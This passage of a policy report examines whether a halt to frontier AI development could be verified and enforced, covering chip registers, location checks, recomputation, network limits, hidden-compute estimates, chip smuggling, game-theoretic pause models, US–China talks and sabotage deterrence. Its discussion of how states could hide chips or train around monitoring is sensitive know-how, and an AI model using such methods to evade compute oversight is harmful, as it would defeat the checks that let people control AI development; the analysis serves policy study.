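The visibility of violations seems to affect how a moratorium fails more than whether it fails. The Soviet Union could not hide a large nuclear test in the atmosphere, so its rivals knew within hours that the moratorium was over. They took more than a decade to learn the scale of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program. These patterns are only suggestive, because with five factors and six cases, many explanations fit the table equally well.

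*Advanced AI governance* distinguishes research on whether attempts to start governing a technology succeed from research on whether the resulting rules work. In all six cases, the attempt to start governing succeeded, so the cases provide no evidence about proposed halts that governments ignored.

Successful restraint is easy to overlook. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today, and hardly anyone remembers that Sweden once planned to build a bomb but abandoned the plan. It is also a mistake to count it as restraint when states drop a technology that nobody much wanted. The United States cancelled its nuclear-powered bomber in 1961 after spending about $1 billion, but it lost little because missiles could do the job better.

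Suppose that ten halts failed and ten succeeded, but historians noticed every failure and only four successes. Restraint would seem to work 29% of the time instead of 50%. If five of the ten successes concerned technologies that nobody wanted, the success rate for the others would be five in 15, or 33%. Overlooking successes makes the estimate too low, while including technologies that nobody wanted makes it too high, and nobody knows which error is larger.

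### Where AI differs

AI is worth far more to its developers than most of these technologies were. Genentech began its insulin work with $100,000 of venture capital, while Anthropic's commitments to buy compute are about eight million times as large. AI also has no substitute as good as the ones that replaced CFCs. Specialised systems for tasks such as predicting protein shapes could fill part of the gap, and a halt that left companies free to sell them would be easier to sustain. But these systems would not satisfy a government that wanted general-purpose AI for its army.

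An inspector can recognise a CFC from its chemistry, but a general-purpose AI model, like a biotechnology plant, can serve peaceful or hostile ends. The Soviet Union exploited that ambiguity when it hid biological weapons work in drug companies. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an early draft AI treaty, borrowed principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties, which have inspectors. But it left the creation of its own inspection agency to later negotiations, and similar talks on biological weapons collapsed in 2001.

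The speed of AI development makes slow detection more dangerous. Illegal CFC-11 emissions rose for about five years before scientists reported them, and the world could tolerate the delay because the ozone layer changes slowly. A secret AI project that went undetected for five years might already have succeeded. The Montreal Protocol also became easier to maintain over time, as companies closed old factories and invested in substitutes. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that an AI pause would become harder to maintain, because the growing stock of compute would let a violator reach the frontier sooner.

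Gan also sees reasons for hope, because a pause between two leading AI powers would involve few players with a large shared stake. The gene-editing scientist He Jiankui could buy what he needed from ordinary laboratory suppliers, but a frontier AI developer depends on chips that very few companies can make.

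## Whether a halt could be verified across borders

A government that halts its own AI development will want to verify that its rivals have done the same. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists what verification might cover, including the size of a training run, the safety tests a developer applied, their results, and what a model does once people are using it.

Inspectors would have to confirm that declared data centres do only what the agreement allows and that no large undeclared ones exist. Checking a declared site resembles an audit, because the owner lets the inspectors in. To find undeclared sites, inspectors would have to search without knowing where to start or whether there is anything to find.

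Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, further divide the work by whether activity is declared. For declared activity, inspectors check that a company produced its models the way it says it did and that the models pass the required tests. To detect undeclared activity, they account for all the work done in known data centres and then try to rule out hidden ones. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Small devices are much harder to supervise, and Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile equipment such as AI-enabled weapons.

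### Why most proposals track chips

Chips are the easiest part of a training run to track. Anyone can copy data and algorithms in seconds, electricity has many other uses, and skilled people can work almost anywhere. Only a handful of firms design AI chips, including Nvidia and China's Huawei. TSMC makes them, and its main rivals are Samsung, Intel and the Chinese company SMIC. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need.

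Inspectors could search for data centres using satellite images or electricity records. This works for giant sites, but developers are learning to train one model across several locations, so a hidden project could use smaller sites that are harder to spot.

A chip register would start at the factory, where inspectors would count the silicon wafers going in and the working chips coming out, and record a serial number for each chip. The register would then record each chip's transfer to the company that builds it into a server, to the buyer, and to a licensed data centre, where inspectors would check that it had arrived. If a factory processes 1,000 wafers with room for 60 large chips on each, and a fifth of the chips are defective, 48,000 should enter the register and 12,000 should be scrap. An error of five percentage points in the defect rate would leave 3,000 chips unaccounted for, so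 inspectors would also need to see the scrap destroyed.

A chip register exposes commercial secrets about sales and manufacturing, but nothing about AI models, and it needs little new technology. The main gap is the millions of chips that companies sold before the register began. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the AI Futures Project's plan to slow AI development would find them. Most are in data centres so large that they use as much electricity as a power station produces, and the sales records of Nvidia, TSMC and other companies should lead to most of the rest.

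A location check can then confirm that a chip is roughly where its owner says it is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip from a server in Singapore puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres, which rules out China.

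The check requires no site visit and reveals only the chip's approximate location. But it depends on the key staying secret, and a chip that stops responding may have been stolen, broken or just switched off. Some version of the method is already entering commercial use. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of their chips.

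### Six layers of monitoring

Knowing where a chip is does not tell inspectors what it is doing. For that, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification:

- security features built into the chips, which could record what they run;
- network taps, which copy the data that passes between chips;
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use;
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
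- interviews with staff;
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

Each of the six layers, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so a weakness in one need not ruin the whole system. If each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, and they worked independently, at least one would expose it 98% of the time. In practice they would not be fully independent, because whistleblower programmes and interviews would probably both fail if everyone on a secret project were loyal to it.

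The verification layers that rely on people could start almost immediately. Baker and colleagues think that without substantial further research, a determined state could probably get around the technical layers. Security features on the chips could give inspectors the most complete view, but a government would have to trust chips designed by its rival's companies. External devices avoid some of this problem because both sides can examine them before installation. Engineers can also fit some of these devices to existing machines.

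Power readings reveal little confidential information, but they are weak evidence. To test them, one experimenter asked Anthropic's Fable to train a small model so that its power use traced the outline of a reclining man, and the picture was recognisable. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that other summary figures are also not enough, including a model's total training compute and the way a data centre divides its work between training and inference (running a finished model).

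### How to tell training from ordinary use

During a halt, a data centre might be allowed to run existing models but not to train new ones. In July 2026 the same experimenter, who claimed no expertise in the field, assessed how well Plan A's methods could enforce such a rule and listed the questions they left open. He set a target of making secret training on monitored chips 1,000 times slower without much disruption to ordinary use. A greater slowdown would achieve little, because even on an optimistic estimate about 0.1% of the world's compute would escape monitoring.

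One method is to limit the data links between machines. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls fast communication between chips a key requirement for training state-of-the-art systems. During training, chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights, whereas chips that answer users' questions mostly send and receive text. Plan A would remove the fast network that connects the racks (cabinets of chips) in a data centre.

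The assessment pointed out that the slower network left in place would still be fast enough for training, so inspectors would have to limit it too. At 10 megabytes per second, which might be enough for ordinary use, a rack would need more than a day to send one full update for a model with a trillion weights. Limiting the network this way exposes almost no secrets and costs little. However, training methods that need less communication could reduce the slowdown to a factor of about ten, according to a rough estimate that nobody has tested at frontier scale.

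Inspectors could also have each rack's memory erased regularly to keep it from building up a partly trained model. In an early test, a verifiable erasure took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. One of Plan A's authors suggested changes that might reduce the time to minutes.

Another method, recomputation, checks the work itself. A device records what goes into and comes out of the racks. Inspectors pick records at random, run the approved model on the same inputs, and see whether the outputs match. If they recheck only one computation in 1,000, they have a 63% chance of catching an operator who has run 1,000 forbidden ones, and a 95% chance if there are 3,000. The assessment suggests that about 1% of a data centre's compute would be enough for this. The software would also have to give exactly the same output every time it is run on the same input, and one AI company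 says this makes it about 5% slower.

With recomputation, it is difficult to decide who should own the machine that repeats the work. If the inspectors own it, they can examine the code directly, but they may also learn trade secrets and read users' conversations. A strict limit on outgoing data would protect the model itself, because a model with a trillion weights would take about 250 years to leak at one kilobit per second. However, a valuable algorithm that fits on one page could still leak.

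If the inspected country owns the machine, its secrets are safer, but inspectors cannot read the code. They would have to use the amount of data and computation behind each output to judge whether training was possible. A large training run needs at least a million times more data or computation than a normal answer does. A recent proposal relies on this difference, and the assessment calls the proposal promising but does not settle whether it works.

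A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it, so it could allow inspection while preserving secrecy. The operator first commits to an approved model by publishing a digital fingerprint of it. Inspectors then choose outputs at random, and the operator proves that the approved model produced them. The inspectors can check the proof without seeing the model.

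Such proofs require enormous amounts of computing. In the assessor's small experiments, proving a result took more than a million times as long as computing it. He argued that this might be acceptable if inspectors checked only about one word fragment in a billion. He first estimated that a few gigabytes of forbidden data could then go undetected, but later corrected this to tens of terabytes, about 10,000 times as much. One of Plan A's authors reported that specialists expected the proofs to need thousands of times more computing than the experiments suggested, though better methods were on the way. Past systems of this kind have also contained errors that let operators prove false statements.

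| Method | What it can show | Secrets at risk | Main cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and factory inspection | How many new chips exist and who has them | Sales and manufacturing data | Inspectors at factories and data centres | Could begin with existing methods |
| Location checks | A chip's approximate position | Location of private sites | Secure keys and trusted servers | Early commercial use |
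| Sensors and network taps | Power use and data traffic | Few from sensors, potentially many from taps | Tamper-proof devices that both sides trust | Needs development |
| Recomputation | That sampled outputs came from approved work | Code, models and users' data if inspectors own the machine | About 1% of compute, and slightly slower software | Needs large-scale tests |
| Limits on data links | That racks cannot easily train a model together | Almost none | Changes to networks | Simple to install, uncertain effect |
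| Zero-knowledge proofs | That sampled outputs came from an approved model | Almost none | More than a million times the original computation | Research stage |

Scott Alexander, who wrote "Introducing Plan A" and contributed to the plan itself, says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. That estimate seems optimistic for equipment that hostile intelligence services would try to defeat. Alexander has also recommended grants to organisations working on the equipment. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* presents a first design and invites experts to find its flaws on paper before anyone tests it in a laboratory.

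### How much compute could stay hidden

Plan A estimates that the United States and China could locate about 98.5% of existing chips. A more detailed estimate covers a well-run Chinese effort that started hiding chips a year before the agreement. With 80% confidence, that effort would have between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute hidden when the agreement began, without giving the United States clear evidence of a violation. The 1.5% of chips left unlocated in the first estimate is slightly above the top of this range. The range assumes that the American government carries out the plan competently.

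When Plan A came out, its median estimate for such a project was the equivalent of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, before allowing for the chance that someone would discover it. That is more than twice what xAI had at the end of 2025, judging by Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). If each H100-equivalent used a kilowatt, including cooling, the project would need 1.5 gigawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce. Newer chips would need less power. Plan A imagines a project of this size beneath a hydroelectric dam.

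They estimate that a project with the hidden 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A critic found this puzzling, because the halt in Plan A begins only about a year before companies would otherwise have built superintelligence. The project would take longer partly because it would have so little compute. A company with 20% of the world's compute has about 13 times as much, so if progress depended on compute alone, the project would need about 13 years to do what the company could do in one.

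But progress also depends on ideas. Plan A would make research public, so a secret project could use other people's discoveries. The project's chips would wear out, though, and would be hard to replace secretly while inspectors watched the factories. Plan A reports that members of its team had different intuitions about hidden projects and remain substantially uncertain. It also warns that such projects become much more dangerous if an agreement starts after AI has begun to automate AI research. The ten-year estimate therefore supports an early agreement, but it is a poor basis for assuming that a later one would be equally safe.

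### American export controls as a test

The United States has already tried to keep track of AI chips. It began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers nevertheless brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

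Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. First, it added up nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents from indictments and press investigations, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. Second, it estimated how many traders sold smuggled chips in China and how much each sold, which gave about 700,000. It is encouraging that the two estimates are similar, but both rely heavily on guesses. For example, Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, partly because that is a typical detection rate for tax evasion.

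The share that got past export controls was thus about twice the share that Plan A expects to remain hidden, and even the low estimate is 1.3% of the world's compute. The comparison is imperfect, because American inspectors could not search Chinese data centres and selling these chips is legal within China, whereas under a treaty both governments would have agreed to inspections. However, a state determined to cheat would have more resources than most smugglers, and smuggled chips are the ones with inaccurate sales records.

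Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, illustrates both the strengths and the weaknesses of tracking chips. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. When Nvidia checked the company's sites, it catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Comparing import records with a physical count, as a chip register is meant to allow, exposed a gap of about 50,000 processors, more than a third of the imports. The gap does not prove smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of these chips reached China.

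The US government took much longer to act on that information. Its inquiry began in 2024, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal no-sell list in June 2025, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. The Commerce Department did not blacklist the company until 23 November 2026. Megaspeed and six related companies were the first additions to the blacklist in 13 months. The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* reports that, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, the government had held off listing more than 100 other firms that officials had flagged as security risks.

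The rules also allowed a Chinese developer to rent time on restricted chips in a foreign data centre. Counting chips could not prevent this, because the chips stayed where they were registered. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address the gap. New controls that took effect three days later require licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempt American companies and their subsidiaries, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

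Experts disagreed about what the blacklisting covered. Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on export controls, said it omitted the provision that normally extends a ban to foreign-made chips containing American technology. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, so he thought the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's supply. The Commerce Department replied that selling any advanced AI chip to the company was now illegal, wherever it came from. Tom's Hardware largely agrees with the department, because a separate rule already covers such chips worldwide. Congress may go further with the updated AI OVERWATCH Act, which lawmakers want to add to the annual defence bill. The act would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

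### How thresholds age

The MIRI draft assumes that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given task to a third each year. At that rate, work that once took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ after about 2.1 years and 10²⁴, the draft's limit for training, after about 4.2 years.

The rate is uncertain. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from models released between 2012 and 2023 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of five to 14 months. The MIRI draft's rate is slightly faster than their central estimate.

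| Time for the necessary computation to halve | Efficiency gain per year | Years until 10²⁵ operations do the work of 10²⁶ | Years until 10²⁴ do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 7.6 months | 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.9 | 7.8 |

These figures may overstate the danger from small projects, because some important improvements help more in large training runs than in small ones. They may also be too low for current research, because the leading companies now use AI to improve their algorithms and do not publish how fast they are progressing.

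Limits on the number of chips also weaken over time, because newer chips do more work. Epoch AI counts Megaspeed's 50,000 missing processors as 111,000 H100-equivalents. An agreement can correct for this by limiting computing power instead of the number of chips. The MIRI draft does this, allowing people to keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside declared facilities. But if algorithms became three times as efficient every year, after five years those 16 could do work that would take almost 3,900 today.

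As the limits came down, inspectors would have to supervise many more owners, including universities and small companies. Alexander expects verification to become impossible once ordinary academic hardware can train a dangerous system, because anyone could hide a few machines. This is one reason Plan A aims to finish its work within a decade or two.

### Checking what researchers do

Governments could slow this process by restricting the research that makes algorithms more efficient, but they would have to verify those restrictions too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help. It does not settle which research an agreement should prohibit, and it concentrates on three kinds of possible violator: secret state projects, known AI companies, and independent researchers with few resources.

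Research is harder to monitor than chips because much of it needs little equipment. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic improvements used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developing about half of them took less computing power than eight H100s provide, or about 10²¹ operations in total, which eight H100s could perform in under four days. The MIRI draft would let people keep twice as many chips undeclared and run experiments ten times as large without permission. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster this small.

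However, an idea that works in a small experiment often fails in a large one. Researchers who want to advance the frontier must eventually test at scale, which is easier to detect. Scher therefore recommends checking the code of training runs in monitored data centres for unfamiliar methods. A secret group might still discover a better algorithm but would have trouble using it on the largest clusters.

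Inspectors could station full-time auditors at companies known to do related work, as the American nuclear regulator has done at every power plant since 1978. An AI system could read the companies' code and experiment records and alert a human only when it found something suspicious. Companies would register research plans in advance, which would prevent accidental violations and make deliberate ones harder to excuse. Inspectors could test new models for improvements that the declared research did not explain. The AI system could make mistakes, though, and nobody can reliably predict how a research idea will affect a model's abilities.

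Scher relies mainly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find secret projects. An American programme for reporting financial misconduct offers informants 10–30% of the penalties and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could add asylum for informants and their families. Inspectors could also demand access to suspicious sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a right to such inspections, but none has used it.

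Large-scale screening would produce many false alarms. Suppose inspectors used a lie detector to question 30,000 AI researchers, 30 of whom worked on a secret project. If the test caught 80% of liars and wrongly flagged 5% of honest people, it would flag 24 of the 30 and about 1,500 innocent researchers. Real polygraphs may do worse, since scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Scher thinks that even a weak signal could justify further investigation, but warns that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

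Making the research illegal would discourage many people before anyone investigated them. Companies would stop investing in it, and most scientists would rather not risk prison. Scher informally guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative.

So few people can advance frontier AI that governments can still know who many of them are. That advantage will fade if research is taken over by AI systems, which are easy to copy and, if small, can run on consumer hardware. A secret project might then need only chips and an existing model, with few employees who could talk to inspectors. This is why Scher considers undeclared data centres the hardest problem in verifying limits on research.

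## Whether rival states would join, comply and enforce

Inspectors can only report that a country has broken an agreement. Governments must first want the agreement, and someone must be willing to act against violators. If governments cannot do this together, a country could still unilaterally stop developing advanced AI, though opponents say this would leave the technology to its rivals.

### What one country can do alone

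If the United States banned frontier training and no other country followed, an American company might try to move. It could register in Malaysia within weeks, but it would also need tens of thousands of chips there. The November export rules exempt American companies, so a ban would have to end that exemption or forbid American companies from training frontier models anywhere. Companies' threats to leave are poor evidence of what they would do. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the threat within days.

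American law has much less power over foreign developers. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. A few months earlier it had estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average. The two estimates come from separate analyses and predate the leading models of mid-2026. They also compare only released models, so they exclude any that American companies use internally before release.

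Open-weight models cross borders most easily. An American ban on training would not stop Americans from downloading a Chinese model, and a rule that kept a dangerous ability out of American products might delay its spread by only a few months.

However, these lags arose while the leader kept advancing. Followers read the leader's papers, hire its staff and train their models on its outputs, so they would soon have less to copy if the leader stopped.

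### How a follower catches up

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this effect mathematically. In the model, the follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Its own research adds a certain amount each month. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, so it slows as the follower gets closer.

In a simplified version, the leader is 100 points ahead. Each month, the follower gains 3.4 points from its own research and closes 13.2% of the remaining gap through diffusion. It starts at 16.6 points a month, fast enough to cover 100 points in six months. But diffusion slows as the gap shrinks. If the leader halts, the follower is still about 31 points behind after six months and gaining only 7.5 points a month. It takes 12 months to catch up, twice as long as it would at its starting speed.

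The full model also lets compute grow and lets AI speed up research. It too has the follower start six months behind and catch a halted leader in 12 months. Both numbers are inputs that Gan took from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and the model uses them to calculate that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but learned nothing from the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

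A government that wants more time could slow either diffusion or the follower's own research. In the model, halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to almost 15, and cutting the speed of the follower's research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. A country planning a halt would therefore have reason to guard its companies' algorithms as well as its chips.

A country that slows down alone can also make the world less safe. The table gives the model's probability of a catastrophe anywhere under several policies. The first column of results covers the case where the country that finishes first can end the danger from the other's programme, for instance by using its AI for defence. The second covers the case where both programmes run to completion.

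| Policy | First to finish ends the danger | Both programmes finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Leader slows whenever its monthly risk would pass a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Leader's researchers may use only older models | 87% | 97% |
| Both countries pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

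The risk ceiling reduces the danger from the leader's own programme, but it slows the leader most at the end, when its systems are strongest. The follower then has time to catch up, and two very dangerous programmes run at the same time. An early pause avoids most of this problem, because the leader pauses while its systems are still weaker and has learned more about safety by the time it builds stronger ones.

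The percentages depend on a pessimistic assumption, also from the AI Futures Project, that the leader's programme alone would carry a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. They depend even more on which column's assumption is used. A 12-month pause by the leader cuts the risk by 51 percentage points under the first and by five under the second.

### How long both sides would keep an agreement

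If both countries pause, neither gains on the other, but each could cheat. Gan gives a government 2.5 points if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other never responds, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. As in the AI companies' race, each side does better by advancing, whether or not the other does, unless it might get caught.

A cheat whose rival finds out in time gets 1.0 instead of 3.2, because the rival resumes development too. Once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32%, the average value of cheating falls to 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement. Inspectors would therefore need only a surprisingly low detection rate, but it would deter only a government that weighs the odds. One that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of avoiding timely discovery.

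"In time" means within the response window, the time a country has to act before a cheat's gain becomes decisive. In the main example, this is the time the follower would need to catch the halted leader. The window shrinks during a pause because installed compute doubles every six months in the model, so a project that starts secretly in the second year can use many more chips than one that started on the first day. Inspectors who needed ten months to find a secret project would be quick enough if it started when the pause began, but not if it started a year later.

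More intensive monitoring can make up for a shorter window, but it costs more. Both countries will pay for it only as long as they value a monitored pause more than an open race.

| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of pausing after that cost | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
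| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. If both countries also carry out the same safety research and inspectors verify it, the pause becomes more valuable and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, by which time the planned 36-month pause would end before a country that cheated could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the two countries would never agree to start.

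Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. Small changes to the assumptions shift the results considerably. Cooperation would end at month 10.9 if a government needed two months to restart its programme, or if compute doubled every three months. If the leader could expect 55% of the control after an open race instead of half, the follower would gain less from pausing, and cooperation would end at month 10.8. The example also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, even though the leader would still reach the most advanced systems first after restarting on schedule.

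The direction of the effect is more reliable than the dates, and it supports a limit on chip production like the optional one in the MIRI draft. Rivals of equal strength also have less time to react. If Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, is right that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", an agreement would be easier to police now than after they catch up, though China might not want an agreement that keeps it behind.

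When Gan replaces the milder risks in the game with the scenario's 80% risk from a race, restarting becomes so dangerous that the leader prefers to stay paused even after catching the follower cheating. The follower knows this, so it has no reason to fear discovery. The threat to restart becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and cooperation then lasts until month 10.4. Governments that take the danger most seriously may need a punishment for cheating other than rejoining the race.

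### Why inspection can threaten security

The model includes the money and effort that monitoring takes, but letting a rival's inspectors in also creates a security risk. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an agreement needs enough transparency to show that each side is complying, but not so much that it exposes either side to attack. Where no level of inspection meets both conditions, states keep arming even though they would all be better off with a deal. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in great-power rivalry before the Second World War, in the Cold War, and in the attempts to disarm Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

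A government might fear that inspections would help its rivals plan an attack. American intelligence used the United Nations inspections in Iraq in the 1990s to learn about Saddam Hussein's security apparatus, and in December 1998 American and British forces bombed parts of it. An inspector at a data centre would likewise learn where its power and cooling come from, who works there and how its network is arranged, all of which would help a saboteur. Both sides would also know that a full register of AI facilities would serve as a list of targets.

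Methods that check a computation without revealing the model would do little to hide the building that houses the computers. Inspectors from a neutral country might help if each government trusted them not to pass on what they saw.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The American and Chinese governments now talk regularly about AI, but not about stopping it. In May 2026, the week after President Trump visited Beijing, China confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI (South China Morning Post, 2026).

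Calls from American executives for a slowdown did not bring the US and Chinese governments closer to one. Amodei's September essay also urged the United States to curb China's AI capabilities, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served nobody's interests. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that senior figures in China's AI industry have generally not argued for slowing down on safety grounds. The ministry did not say it would refuse a mutual limit, and any government would find it hard to welcome a proposal for restraint that came with a plan to hold that government back.

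When Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September, he said that people must keep AI "always under human control". Trump had written earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed new guardrails. The White House then announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for all AI, and a channel for the two countries to contact each other about incidents. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward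 global governance".

Bessent set out the American aims in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. He added that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

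Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. The official Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), was broader and vaguer. In it, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

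Leaders can put such agreements in writing when they want to. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both governments included this in their summaries of the meeting. The Shenzhen understanding covers more kinds of military action than the 2024 commitment, but without a text nobody can say what counts as "major" or what "involved" requires. It limits only how armies use AI, so developers remain free to build more capable systems.

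Neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow AI development. Bessent said after the summit that the United States "must stay ahead", and Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. Trump also said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". In the same week, his administration tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies' remote access to these chips "has been curtailed", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

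MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement sketches how the two countries might move from first contacts to a treaty. They would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, while each tracked its own chips and research. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and give each other advance notice of major training runs, and after that they would test verification methods together. As of December 2026, the two countries have an incident channel and a plan to compare testing methods. They have announced neither advance notice of training runs nor joint work on verification, the steps that would prepare them for a halt.

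### From sanctions to attacks on facilities

Under the MIRI draft, a government that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, and the accused would have five days to respond. If the Executive Council confirmed a violation, it could demand extra monitoring, call for sanctions or make the offender give up AI hardware.

Article XII then allows members to act against any state or group when they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. They could restrict its trade, freeze its assets, deny its citizens visas or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort they could launch a narrow cyber or military attack on the facility. Under MIRI's conditions, members must have exhausted the alternatives first, except in an emergency. They must also limit the harm to others, state their reasons publicly and stop once the project stops. The council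 would review whether the attack was necessary, proportionate and properly aimed.

The procedure would work best against a small country. The United States and China must both agree to the council's decisions, so either could presumably block a finding against itself. If one of them cheated, the other would have to act alone, and sanctions would damage both economies. A member that wants to withdraw must give 12 months' notice, and the others may use that year to make sure that it does not keep the means to build superintelligence, but a great power could refuse to cooperate.

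*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that states could restrain one another without a treaty. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They compare the AI powers' situation to mutual assured destruction, in which neither side starts a nuclear war because the other would retaliate. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, they argue, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals might start by spying and covertly interfering with a training run, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centre. No state would try because each would expect this response. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and think it already describes the great powers' situation.

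| | MIRI draft | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the rule | A treaty | Each state's own threats |
| Reason to act | Credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence | A rival's bid for AI dominance |
| First steps | Questions, inspections and sanctions | Spying and covert sabotage |
| Last step | A limited attack on the facility | An attack on the data centre |
| What may continue | Existing AI and narrow applications | Any development that rivals tolerate |

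The great advantage of deterrence by sabotage is that no state has to sign an agreement. But each government has to guess how much progress its rivals will accept, and deterrence does nothing to make governments work on safety.

### Objections to using force

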